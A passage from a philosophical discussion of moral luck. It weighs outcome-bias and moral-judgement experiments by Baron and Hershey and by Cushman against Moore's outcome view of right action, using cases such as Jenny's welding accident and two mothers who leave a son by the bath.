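Baron and Hershey asked their participants about the quality of the thinking behind a decision. Moore could agree that luck doesn't affect that quality, and therefore that the participants made a mistake. So outcome bias doesn't refute the outcome view, but it weakens the argument from the feeling that success vindicates a risk. People who confuse the result of a decision with the quality of the thinking behind it would have that feeling even if the outcome view were false.

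Cushman's results for wrongness don't separate the subjective-probability view, which they seem to support, from the chance view. The partner seems to be in the same danger in every version of the welding story, and escapes only by happening to let go. If Jenny doesn't expect to burn her partner, the story resembles the hidden bomb when the partner is burned and the lucky ignition when the partner lets go. If she does expect to and the partner lets go, the story resembles the known bomb. No version resembles the unlucky ignition, in which the car is sound. To test the chance view, an experiment would have to vary the danger while keeping the agent's beliefs and the result the same.

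The question "How wrong was Jenny's behaviour?" may also lead people to judge Jenny herself. It would be more informative to ask what somebody should have done in a case like Jill's, where the doctor knows that the safe drug isn't the best one.

Even a perfect survey would only show what people believe about rightness, and they could all be wrong. But philosophers who use ordinary judgements as evidence, as Moore did, have to accept that evidence when it goes against them. On Moore's view, Anna acted wrongly when she left her son by the bath, while Beth, whose son was unharmed, did not act wrongly if nothing else she could have done would have turned out better. But 89% of the people who compared the two mothers rated their acts as equally wrong.
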